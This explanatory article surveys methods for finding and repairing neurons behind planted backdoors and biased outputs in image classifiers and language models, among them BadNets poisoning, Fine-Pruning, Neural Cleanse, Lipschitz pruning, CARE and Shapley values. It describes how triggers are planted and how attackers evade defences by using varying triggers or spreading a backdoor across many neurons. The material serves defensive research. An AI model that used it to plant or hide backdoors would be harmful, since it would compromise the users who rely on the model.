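# Finding the neurons behind backdoors and biased outputs in neural networks, and what the search costs

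## Backdoors, biased outputs and the idea of a responsible neuron

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between those units until the network gives correct answers for most of the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules down, so a network that scores well on ordinary tests can still have behaviour that its users don't want or know about.

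One such behaviour is a backdoor, which someone plants in the network and which appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Another is unfairness, a measurable dependence of the network's outputs on a protected attribute such as race or gender. It usually enters through the training data without anyone intending it. Retraining from scratch might fix either problem, but it is expensive, and people who download a finished model often lack its training data. Many researchers have therefore tried to find the particular neurons that produce the unwanted behaviour (localisation) and change only those (repair), hoping to leave the network's other abilities intact.

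### What counts as a neuron

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. Its output, called its activation, is a = φ(w·x + b), where x is the vector of the previous layer's outputs and w is the vector of weights.

Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. The filter applies the same formula to each small patch and produces a map of activations, called a channel. Each point on the map is technically a unit, but all of them share one filter, so it makes sense to treat the channel as a single neuron. *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts neurons this way, which gives 4,224 for VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

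Transformers, the networks behind large language models, represent each word or word fragment (token) as a vector. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token separately. In the gated version of this block, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes as standard in recent Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the token's vector, passes one through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the two: h = σ(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x). The block multiplies h by the neuron's own output vector, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) explains, and adds up the contributions of all its neurons. *BadNets*-era networks had nothing quite like this gated block. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a simpler, ungated block, has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in total.

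The word "neuron" covers all three cases because each neuron has its own incoming weights and its own output, and affects later layers only through its own outgoing weights. An experimenter can therefore read that output, fix it at zero (ablation) or rescale it without changing the neighbouring neurons. The cases differ in how many numbers a neuron outputs. A channel produces a map for each image and a transformer neuron produces one number per token, so a method has to specify which positions or tokens to average over.

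### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a network and gets the finished weights back. The user fixes the architecture, so a malicious trainer cannot add a separate detector for the trigger and must encode the backdoor in the weights. The trainer does this by data poisoning, which involves copying a random portion of the training images, stamping the trigger on each copy, and replacing the correct label with the one the trainer wants. The trainer then adds the copies to the training set and trains more or less as usual.

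A single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit image was enough to trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a traffic-sign detector, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused 90.3% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs was only slightly lower than without the backdoor (89.3%, against 90.0%). When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

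A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input that fools an untampered network. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that an adversarial change works on the image it was designed for, whereas a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary inputs, and only because somebody has altered the model. Localisation methods try to find that alteration.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a backdoored network gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Suppose a test set holds 100 images of each of the ten digits and the attacker's target is 7. If the network labels 985 of the 1,000 images correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.5%. If it labels 873 of the 900 images of other digits as 7 once the trigger is added, its attack success rate is 97%. *Shapley-Guided Neural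 Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes images that already belong to the target class from its definition of attack success rate. If the sevens were included, a classifier with no backdoor that labelled every image correctly would score 10%.

### Two ways to measure unfairness

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses the example of software that decides on loans. One test changes only the applicant's race on an application and checks whether the decision changes. The share of applications for which it does measures unfairness towards individuals. The other test compares groups. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of those over 40 do, the gap is 10 percentage points. With more than two possible outputs, researchers can compare the whole distributions. Sun and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler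 divergence, Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of output y in the two groups. It is zero when the groups receive the same mix of outputs.

The group and individual measures can disagree completely. If two racial groups are the same size, and the software favours one in 50 pairs of otherwise identical applications and the other in 50 more, the group gap is zero even though race decided the outcome in all 100 pairs. Conversely, software that uses only income and savings passes the individual test for age, but it will approve older applicants more often if older people have more of both. Galhotra and colleagues point to Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery, which did not use race as an input but still correlated with it.

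Neither measure provides anything like a trigger. In a backdoored classifier, a single pattern separates the bad cases from the good ones, and each triggered image with the wrong label is individually an error. A ten-point gap in approvals is a property of the whole population. Every rejection may look defensible, and no single application accounts for the gap. The individual test finds pairs with different outcomes, but it doesn't show which outcome was wrong.

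Language models add a further difficulty because the attribute can reach them by many routes. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a set of test sentences where the gender cue can come from a pronoun, a name, a word such as "sister" or a stereotyped occupation such as "nurse". Correct English requires some of the resulting dependence on gender. A model should follow "the sister" with "she", and a repair that prevented this would be a failure.

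### Choose, change and test again

Methods for backdoors and for bias nonetheless share a procedure:

1. Gather inputs that show the bad behaviour and comparable inputs that do not. For a backdoor these are triggered and clean images; a defender who does not know the trigger must first reconstruct a likely one by optimisation (trigger inversion). For bias they are pairs that differ only in the protected attribute, or samples from two groups.
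2. Choose neurons, either by giving each one a score or by searching for a set. The methods differ mostly here, and most of the cost arises here too.
3. Intervene on the chosen neurons, by zeroing them, freezing them or adjusting their weights, and then measure both the bad behaviour and the ordinary performance again.

Sun, Sun and colleagues illustrate the loop in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) with a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of favourable predictions differed between women and men by 1.30 percentage points. This exceeded the 1-point limit they chose for illustration, which they acknowledge is probably too strict for real use. Their method, CARE, ranks all hidden neurons by their estimated effect on the problem, keeps the top 10% and searches for better weights for them, rechecking the gap as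 it goes. It then rejects the repair if accuracy has fallen too far.

That last check is essential because a network that refuses every loan is perfectly fair on both measures but useless. Success therefore requires the violation to fall below a chosen threshold and clean accuracy to stay within a chosen tolerance of its old value.

### Responding, causing and removing

Three questions about a neuron are easily confused: whether it responds when the behaviour occurs, whether it causes the behaviour, and whether changing it removes the behaviour without doing harm elsewhere. Experiments show that the answers can differ for the same neuron.

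A neuron can respond strongly to an input without having any causal role in the output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) compared activations in GPT-2 Small on stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated completions of the same sentence. Its "neurons" are single coordinates of a block's output, a looser use of the word. In the MLP blocks, the largest ratio between stereotyped and other activations was about 700,000. Yet zeroing the hundred highest-ranked coordinates there, one at a time, reduced the likelihood of the stereotyped completion by only 0.03% on average, and increased it in 41% of cases. Part of the explanation may be that a ratio becomes very large whenever the activation in its denominator is close to zero.

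Identifying the neurons that cause a backdoor also does not guarantee that pruning them will remove it. In a traffic-sign classifier, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more they fired on triggered images and found that the top 1% were enough to produce the misclassification. However, they had to prune nearly 30% of the neurons in the layer to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which reduced clean accuracy by about 5 points. They attributed this to redundancy, with lower-ranked neurons still able to activate the backdoor after the top ones were pruned.

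A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited components caused the original behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied how attention heads affect truthfulness in a language model with seven billion parameters. They optimised an edit to the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that seemed most closely linked to truthful answers, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Optimising an edit to 16 random heads often worked just as well. An optimised edit can create new behaviour in components that played no part in the old behaviour, so this finding probably applies more to repairs that search for new weights, as CARE does, than to simply setting neurons to zero. For both kinds of repair, the sensible control is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen neurons.

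When Veloso and Schütze zeroed the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions of gender, the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. But in sentences that did determine the gender, the probability of the right answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. A test made up only of stereotypes would not have detected this harm. Suppressing bias neurons can also damage general knowledge, and the effect varies a good deal by model. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy on multilingual benchmarks by 1.5 points for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 10.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

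### Why a few neurons might be enough

Searching for responsible neurons assumes that a small share of the neurons causes most of the unwanted behaviour. Researchers assume this partly for convenience, since the 4,224 neurons of VGG-16, for example, form 2^4,224 possible subsets, too many for any search to go through. Sun and colleagues concede in the CARE paper that a wrong decision may well be the collective result of every neuron in the network, but add that attributing it to all of them is unlikely to help repair the network.

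There are better reasons to assume that a few neurons are responsible when a backdoor has been planted. The attacker needs the network to behave normally on clean inputs, which favours using parts of the network that stay inactive until the trigger appears, and recognising a fixed pattern is much easier than the network's main task. Some attacks make the assumption true by design. Xiao and colleagues note that the attacker may pick a few neurons and craft a trigger to excite them, or insert a small ready-made sub-network into a clean model.

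Ordinary poisoning can have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of their digit classifier, and three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. To test whether those neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by 20 and retrained the later layers on Swedish signs. Compared with retraining alone, this lowered accuracy on triggered images from 61.6% to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

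Even so, backdoors tend to concentrate in a few neurons but do not always do so. Xiao and colleagues tried to confine backdoors to neurons they had chosen, and kept a network only if silencing those neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. About 71% of their attempts met this threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 52% did on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

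The case for a responsible neuron is weaker for bias than for backdoors. A language model learns stereotypes from the same text as grammar and facts, and no attacker is trying to keep the bias separate from the rest of the network. There is some evidence that bias is concentrated in a few neurons. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that the ten neurons with the highest average importance over 1,000 gender-bias sentences ranked among the top 300 in more than 60% of them. But in *Fairness Pruning* (2026), zeroing the five neurons of Llama-3.2-1B that reacted most to race and ethnicity reduced bias on one prompt and increased it on another. Zeroing neurons that simply produced bias should have reduced it on both prompts, so these neurons more likely carry information about race that the rest of the network uses differently from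 one sentence to the next.

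## Scoring neurons from their activations or weights

The cheapest way to choose neurons is to compute a score for each one from its activations or weights, without switching any of them off. A defender who had the trigger could simply measure how much it changes each activation. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this quantity the trigger-activated change. For channel k it is

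TAC_k = average over test images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖,

where F_k(x) is the map of activations that the channel produces for image x, and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added.

Defenders rarely have the trigger, so the methods in this section replace the trigger-activated change with something they can compute without it. This makes the methods quick but limits what defenders can learn from their scores. Even the true trigger-activated change measures only a neuron's response to the trigger, not its effect on the output.

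### Fine-Pruning: neurons that are quiet on clean data

The *BadNets* experiments had found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that such neurons should be nearly silent on clean images, which a defender can check without knowing the trigger. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
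2. Prune the quietest neuron, measure clean accuracy again, and move on to the next quietest.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in the experiments.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, which lowered the attack success rate while clean accuracy held steady. Finally, it removed neurons that clean inputs needed. Because the defender sees only the clean accuracy, they can't tell when the backdoor is gone and have to keep pruning until accuracy drops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. By the stopping point, it had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77%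 to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The method needs a set of clean labelled images. Scoring takes one forward pass per image, and each accuracy check takes another round of passes.

Ranking neurons by how little they activate on clean inputs misses backdoors that use the same neurons as the network's ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained networks with such backdoors to test their defence. For face recognition, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced the attack success rate. The ranking would miss backdoors that work in either of two ways they point out, by depending on how strongly a neuron fires or by suppressing neurons that clean inputs can activate.

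This is why they added fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, and clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 43.5%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left 2%. When the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, pruning removes nothing important, but clean inputs now activate the neurons that matter, so fine-tuning can change them. The combination reduced the shared backdoor's success rate in the speech network to 0%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the retraining, so these results are weaker evidence than they look that the neurons inactive on clean inputs were responsible for the backdoor.

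Later tests were less favourable. Wang and colleagues found that the method rapidly reduced the performance of their traffic-sign network. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 39% of the time on average after the method was applied.

### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger first

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method of Wang and colleagues, first reconstructs a likely trigger and then measures the activation changes that it causes. It describes a trigger by a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

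A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so the pattern replaces a pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. For a suspected target class y_t, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean images x,

ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ|m|.

Here f is the network, and the loss ℓ is small when the network assigns the altered image to y_t. The second term, the sum of the mask's entries, penalises large triggers. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the optimisation so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in the target class.

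Every class has some trigger of this kind, since covering enough of an image will change its label. The method therefore repeats the optimisation for each class and looks for one whose trigger is unusually small. It finds how far each class's mask size is from the median mask size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a class if the result is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median.

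Suppose that nine classes of a digit classifier need masks of size 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100, and the tenth needs only 12. The median is 77.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, so the tenth class scores 65.5/(1.4826 × 12.5), or about 3.5. None of the others scores above 1.3. (In the real digit experiment, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels and the reconstructed mask had size 12.)

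The method scores neurons only after reconstructing the trigger. It runs clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger, ranks the neurons of one layer by the difference in their activations, and prunes those with the largest differences first until the reconstructed trigger stops working. The choice of layer matters a good deal. In a face-recognition network whose second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, pruning that layer reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, apparently because clean and backdoor behaviour were heavily mixed in such a small layer. When the researchers pruned the last convolutional layer instead, the attack success rate fell below 1% in all four of their *BadNets*-style networks. This required pruning at most 8% of the neurons and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

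The method needs the model's weights and some clean images. Nearly all of its computing time goes to the inversion, which has to run once for every class. For a network that recognised 1,283 faces, each class took 14.6 seconds on average on one GPU, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping most of the runs early and finishing only the suspicious ones reduced this to 1.3 hours.

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, fixed and effective on every image, and it works poorly when any of these conditions fails. On 32×32 traffic-sign images, a square trigger larger than about 14×14 no longer stood out from the triggers of uninfected classes. A trigger that works only on images from one source class requires a search over pairs of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would reduce this factor to its logarithm,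 but they did not evaluate it in detail.

Detecting the backdoor also does not ensure that the neuron ranking is right. Wang and colleagues tested a face-recognition network whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their method flagged the correct class, but the trigger it reconstructed looked different from the real one and activated the backdoor neurons only about half as strongly. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger, the only one a defender would have had, to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

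Newer attacks exploit the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored ResNet-18 image classifiers. It flagged all 20 *BadNets* models, 11 of the 20 whose trigger was a slight warping of the whole image, and none of the 20 whose trigger differed from one image to the next.

Later inversion methods search the network's internal features instead of the input pixels. One of them, BTI-DBF, learns a mask that splits the features of the last hidden layer into a group that supports correct predictions and a group that leads to wrong ones, so it doesn't need a separate run for each class. However, Xu and colleagues noticed that nothing in its objective keeps the mask small. On a *BadNets* model, the mask grew to a total of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, which left hardly any features in the group that leads to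 wrong predictions. The original version detected only 5 of 20 *BadNets* models, and adding a penalty on the mask's size raised this to 18. Feature-space methods detect backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses, but some do worse on the plain patch triggers that Neural Cleanse was designed for.

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) found that every leading defence had at least one of three problems: sensitivity to its settings, restrictive assumptions about the form of the backdoor, or poor performance against an attacker who adapts to it. Garg had earlier helped to design Fine-Pruning.

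### Abnormal distributions before the nonlinearity

Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse both reduce a neuron's behaviour to an average. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022), from the group that proposed the trigger-activated change, looks at the whole distribution of a neuron's pre-activations. A pre-activation is the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinear function is applied. For a channel, the paper takes the largest value on the map. It uses pre-activations because common nonlinear functions cut off all negative values, which distorts the distribution.

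Across many images, the pre-activations of an ordinary neuron roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered images form two separate bell curves. If a share ρ of the training images carries the trigger, the neuron's values follow the mixture

(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ′, σ′²),

where N stands for a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The method assumes that μ and μ′ differ noticeably only in backdoor neurons, and Zheng and colleagues state plainly that it works only when this holds.

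They derive two scores from the mixture. The first is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. It rescales each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1 and computes their differential entropy, −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so a two-humped mixture must score lower. The method prunes neurons whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below their layer's average.

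The second score is for a defender who has only the finished model and a few clean images. It relies on batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each channel by its mean and variance. During training the network keeps running averages of both, and these remain stored in the finished model. If the training data contained triggered images, the stored values for a backdoor neuron reflect the mixture. The defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from clean images and compares them with the stored values μ_B and σ_B, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions:

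D = log(σ_B/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_B)²)/(2σ_B²) − ½.

The divergence is zero when the two pairs of values agree, and the method prunes neurons for which it is unusually high.

Suppose a neuron's values have mean 0 on clean images and mean 5 on triggered ones, with variance 1 in both cases. If 10% of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, which gives a divergence of about 0.28. With 1% poisoned, the divergence is only about 0.012. The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, so they probably tested the method under fairly favourable conditions.

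Both methods score each neuron once, so their running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The second method took 0.39 seconds on a ResNet-18 with 500 images, while the entropy score took 10.69 seconds. Ten clean images were enough to remove three of the backdoors tested.

The hardest case was a backdoor whose trigger looks like a natural reflection in the image. It needed more clean images than the others, possibly because its two bell curves lie closer together. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the backdoor still succeeded 17% of the time after pruning by entropy and 24% after pruning by divergence. Zheng and colleagues did not test backdoors that an attacker creates by editing the weights directly. It isn't obvious how the divergence score could detect these, since its stored averages come from training without triggered images. The score also can't work on a network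 without batch normalisation.

### Channel Lipschitz Pruning: sensitivity from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz Pruning, which Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside the trigger-activated change, needs no images at all. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels must amplify small changes strongly. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this amplification. It is the smallest number L for which

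‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 4, a change in the input can produce a change in the output up to four times as large.

The exact constant is hard to compute for a channel deep inside a network, but it has a simple upper bound. A layer's matrix of weights W can stretch a change by at most its spectral norm σ(W), and the usual nonlinear function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can't stretch it any further. For channel k in layer l, with incoming weights w_k, the stretching factors multiply:

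Lipschitz constant of channel k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}).

Channels in the same layer differ only in the first factor, so computing that factor, the channel's sensitivity s_k, is enough to compare them. In a convolutional layer, the method first merges any batch normalisation into the channel's filter, then rearranges the filter into a matrix and approximates s_k by that matrix's spectral norm.

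The method prunes every channel whose sensitivity exceeds

μ + u·s,

where μ is the mean sensitivity of the layer's K channels and s is their standard deviation, with the squared deviations divided by K. The multiplier u is the only setting. In a ResNet-18 with a *BadNets* backdoor, most of the channels with extreme trigger-activated changes also had abnormally high bounds, which is the main evidence that the score picks out the right channels.

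The cut-off works well when outliers are rare, but it can miss them when they are common. In a layer of 64 channels where 63 have sensitivity 1 and one has sensitivity 4, the mean is about 1.05 and the standard deviation about 0.37. With u = 3, the cut-off is about 2.16, so the method prunes the outlier. If 16 channels have sensitivity 4 and the other 48 still have sensitivity 1, the mean rises to 1.75 and the standard deviation to about 1.30. The cut-off is then about 5.65, so the method prunes nothing.

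Making the 16 channels more sensitive would not help, because the mean and standard deviation would rise with them. At most 1/(1 + u²) of the values in any set can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For u = 3 this is 10%, or at most six channels out of 64. The same limit applies to the pre-activation scores, which use the same kind of cut-off.

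It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. Neural Cleanse had to prune nearly 30% of a layer in the traffic-sign network, which would be well over the ceiling, but some of those neurons may have been harmless and ranked too high. Lowering u raises the ceiling but also prunes more ordinary channels. In the example, u would have to be below about 1.73 to catch the 16 channels, and a cut-off that low would also remove about 4% of the channels in a clean layer whose sensitivities followed a bell curve.

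The best value of u also depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general but found that about 9 was best for VGG-16. With u = 9, the method can prune at most one in every 82 channels in a layer, so it cannot prune any in VGG-16's two 64-channel layers.

The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor for a ResNet-18. One of the attacks tested was a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Pruning removed this backdoor only for a narrow range of u, the narrowest of all the attacks tested, possibly because its channels were less sensitive than those of other backdoors.

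One advantage of looking at the weights is that they can reveal backdoors whose triggers and features are well hidden. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that such backdoors still left prominent neurons in the weights, where pruning and fine-tuning defences could deal with them. Of the nine such defences compared, only Channel Lipschitz Pruning needed no clean data. But the paper also showed that an attacker who controls training can get past these defences by spreading a backdoor across many neurons. A cut-off based on outliers is weakest in this situation.

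### How well the scores match the trigger's real effect

When researchers have the trigger, they can check these scores against the neurons it affects, and the agreement is often poor. Xiao and colleagues tested six localisation methods, including Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and Channel Lipschitz Pruning, and found an average overlap of under 18% between the neurons the methods identified and those that carried the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) also argues that existing scores remove backdoors unreliably because they often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change.

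Their alternative takes the idea behind Neural Cleanse and applies it to the last hidden layer. Let z_i be the activations of that layer for clean image i, and let w_k be the final layer's weights for class k. For each class, the method finds the smallest single shift s that would move every clean image into it:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i.

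Only the final layer separates these activations from the output, so the problem is convex and has one best solution, and the method does not have to optimise through the whole network. The problem is also small. With 500 images and ten classes there are 4,500 constraints, but these reduce to nine because only the image that is hardest to move matters for each rival class.

The class with an unusually small shift is the likely target, and each entry of that shift, s, estimates how much the trigger changes one neuron. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these estimates correlated strongly with the true changes. The method assumes that one shift approximates the trigger's effect on every image, which seems less safe for triggers that work only on certain classes. It also scores only the last hidden layer, where the effects of earlier neurons have already accumulated, so it can't identify the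 earlier neurons responsible. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune the model until it classifies the shifted activations correctly, without trying to find those neurons.

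## Measuring each neuron's contribution to the behaviour

To measure a neuron's effect on the network's behaviour, and not just its response to the trigger, an experimenter has to change the neuron's output and run the network again. The simplest way to do this is single ablation. Let V be a measure of the unwanted behaviour, such as the attack success rate on a set of triggered images, and let N be the set of all neurons. The contribution score of neuron i is then

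score(i) = V(N) − V(N without i).

If a backdoor works on 97% of triggered images but only 60% when neuron i is silenced, the neuron's score is the difference, 0.37. Each neuron requires a separate run over the test images. For the 4,224 channels of VGG-16 and 100 triggered images, this comes to 422,500 forward passes, including 100 for the unaltered network.

The same approach works for unfairness, but the experiment also involves activating neurons. DICE, the debugging tool in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), also looks for neurons that reduce discrimination when they are active. The strongest of these changed the measured discrimination by 4% to 55%, and the most harmful neurons changed it by 0.6% to 18.3%. DICE therefore repairs a network by switching helpful neurons on as well as harmful ones off, since testing only the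 removal of neurons would miss the larger effect.

### Holding a neuron at chosen values

CARE, the method that Sun and colleagues demonstrated on the census network, uses a more general intervention. It holds a neuron x at a value β regardless of the input, and averages the defect y over many sampled inputs:

attribution of x = E[y | do(x = β)].

The do(·) notation, from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the value instead of selecting inputs that happen to produce it. For a backdoor, y is the network's score for the target class. For unfairness, y is the absolute difference between the favourable scores of two people who differ only in the protected attribute. A neuron's output is continuous, with no obvious "on" and "off", so CARE averages over several sampled values of β. The formula doesn't subtract the unaltered network's defect, which is the same for every neuron and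 so doesn't affect the ranking.

The direction of the ranking matters, however. Suppose the favourable score is h₁ + h₂, and only h₁ depends on gender. Holding h₁ at any fixed value removes the gender gap, while holding h₂ fixed leaves it unchanged. The neuron responsible for the bias therefore has the lower attribution. CARE's pseudo-code sorts the attributions and keeps the top 10%, which would select h₂ if "top" means highest. Ranking neurons by how much they change the defect, in either direction, would avoid this.

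On the census network, CARE used 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds to score every hidden neuron. A few neurons stood out, including one in the third hidden layer and one in the fifth, and CARE passed the top 13 to its weight search. Sun and colleagues give the time complexity as O(n), where n is the number of neurons. The number of interventions is proportional to n, but each forward pass also takes longer in a larger network, so the total computation usually grows faster than n.

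Sun and colleagues tested whether the ranking helped by repeating their repairs with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In three image classifiers, adjusting the neurons CARE chose removed almost all of the backdoor, while adjusting random neurons removed less than a tenth of it. This is good evidence that the ranking found neurons that mattered for the backdoor.

The fairness results are harder to interpret because adjusting random neurons reduced unfairness more than adjusting CARE's neurons did, by 74% on average compared with 62%. But it also lowered accuracy by between 4 and 19 points, while CARE's repairs lowered it by at most about 3. Adjusting almost any set of neurons seems to narrow a gap between groups if accuracy doesn't matter. For bias, the ranking may have helped mainly by avoiding changes to the neurons that accuracy depends on.

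### When either of two neurons is enough

Changing one neuron at a time fails when neurons can replace each other. Suppose a backdoor works if either neuron A or neuron B is active, and a third neuron, C, doesn't affect it. Let V(S) be 1 if the backdoor works when only the neurons in the set S are active, and 0 otherwise. Removing A from the full network leaves B, so V stays at 1 and A's score, the drop in V, is 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, and C scores 0 because it is irrelevant, so single ablation can't distinguish the two backdoor neurons from C. Such redundancy would explain why Wang and colleagues had to prune so much of their traffic-sign network before its backdoor stopped working.

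The Shapley value solves this problem by also measuring what a neuron does when others are missing. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's joint reward among the players. Here the players are neurons. Start with every neuron silent, switch them on one at a time in some order, and record how much V rises when each one joins. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Three neurons have six orders:

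| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Whichever of A and B joins first activates the backdoor, and each of them is first in half of the orders. For n neurons, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ),

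where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, only the empty set and {C} contribute, with weights of 1/3 and 1/6, which again gives 1/2.

Now suppose the backdoor needs both A and B. Whichever joins second adds 1, so both neurons still get 1/2. But removing A alone now disables the backdoor, whereas in the first case both neurons had to be removed. Shapley values rank the right neurons at the top in both cases, but they don't show how many to prune. The defender has to prune neurons in ranked order and keep testing.

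Redundancy also makes the scores smaller. If any one of k interchangeable neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, each gets a score of 1/k. An attacker who spread a backdoor over 200 such neurons would reduce each score to 0.005, and a defender would need very precise estimates to distinguish these neurons from irrelevant ones.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to large image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They argue for the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the network's total performance among its neurons that meets three conditions. The conditions are that a neuron that never changes V scores zero, that interchangeable neurons score the same, and that a neuron's score on the sum of two performance measures equals the sum of its scores on each.

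To silence a filter, they fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. Setting the output to zero would also stop the filter from passing on information, but it would shift the values that later layers normally receive. The network might then fail because of this unusual input rather than because it lost the filter's information.

An exact calculation would need V for every subset of neurons, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average by repeatedly starting with the full network and removing filters in a random order. The change in V at each removal is one sample of that filter's contribution. The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the example above, A's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05, and halving it takes 400 orders.

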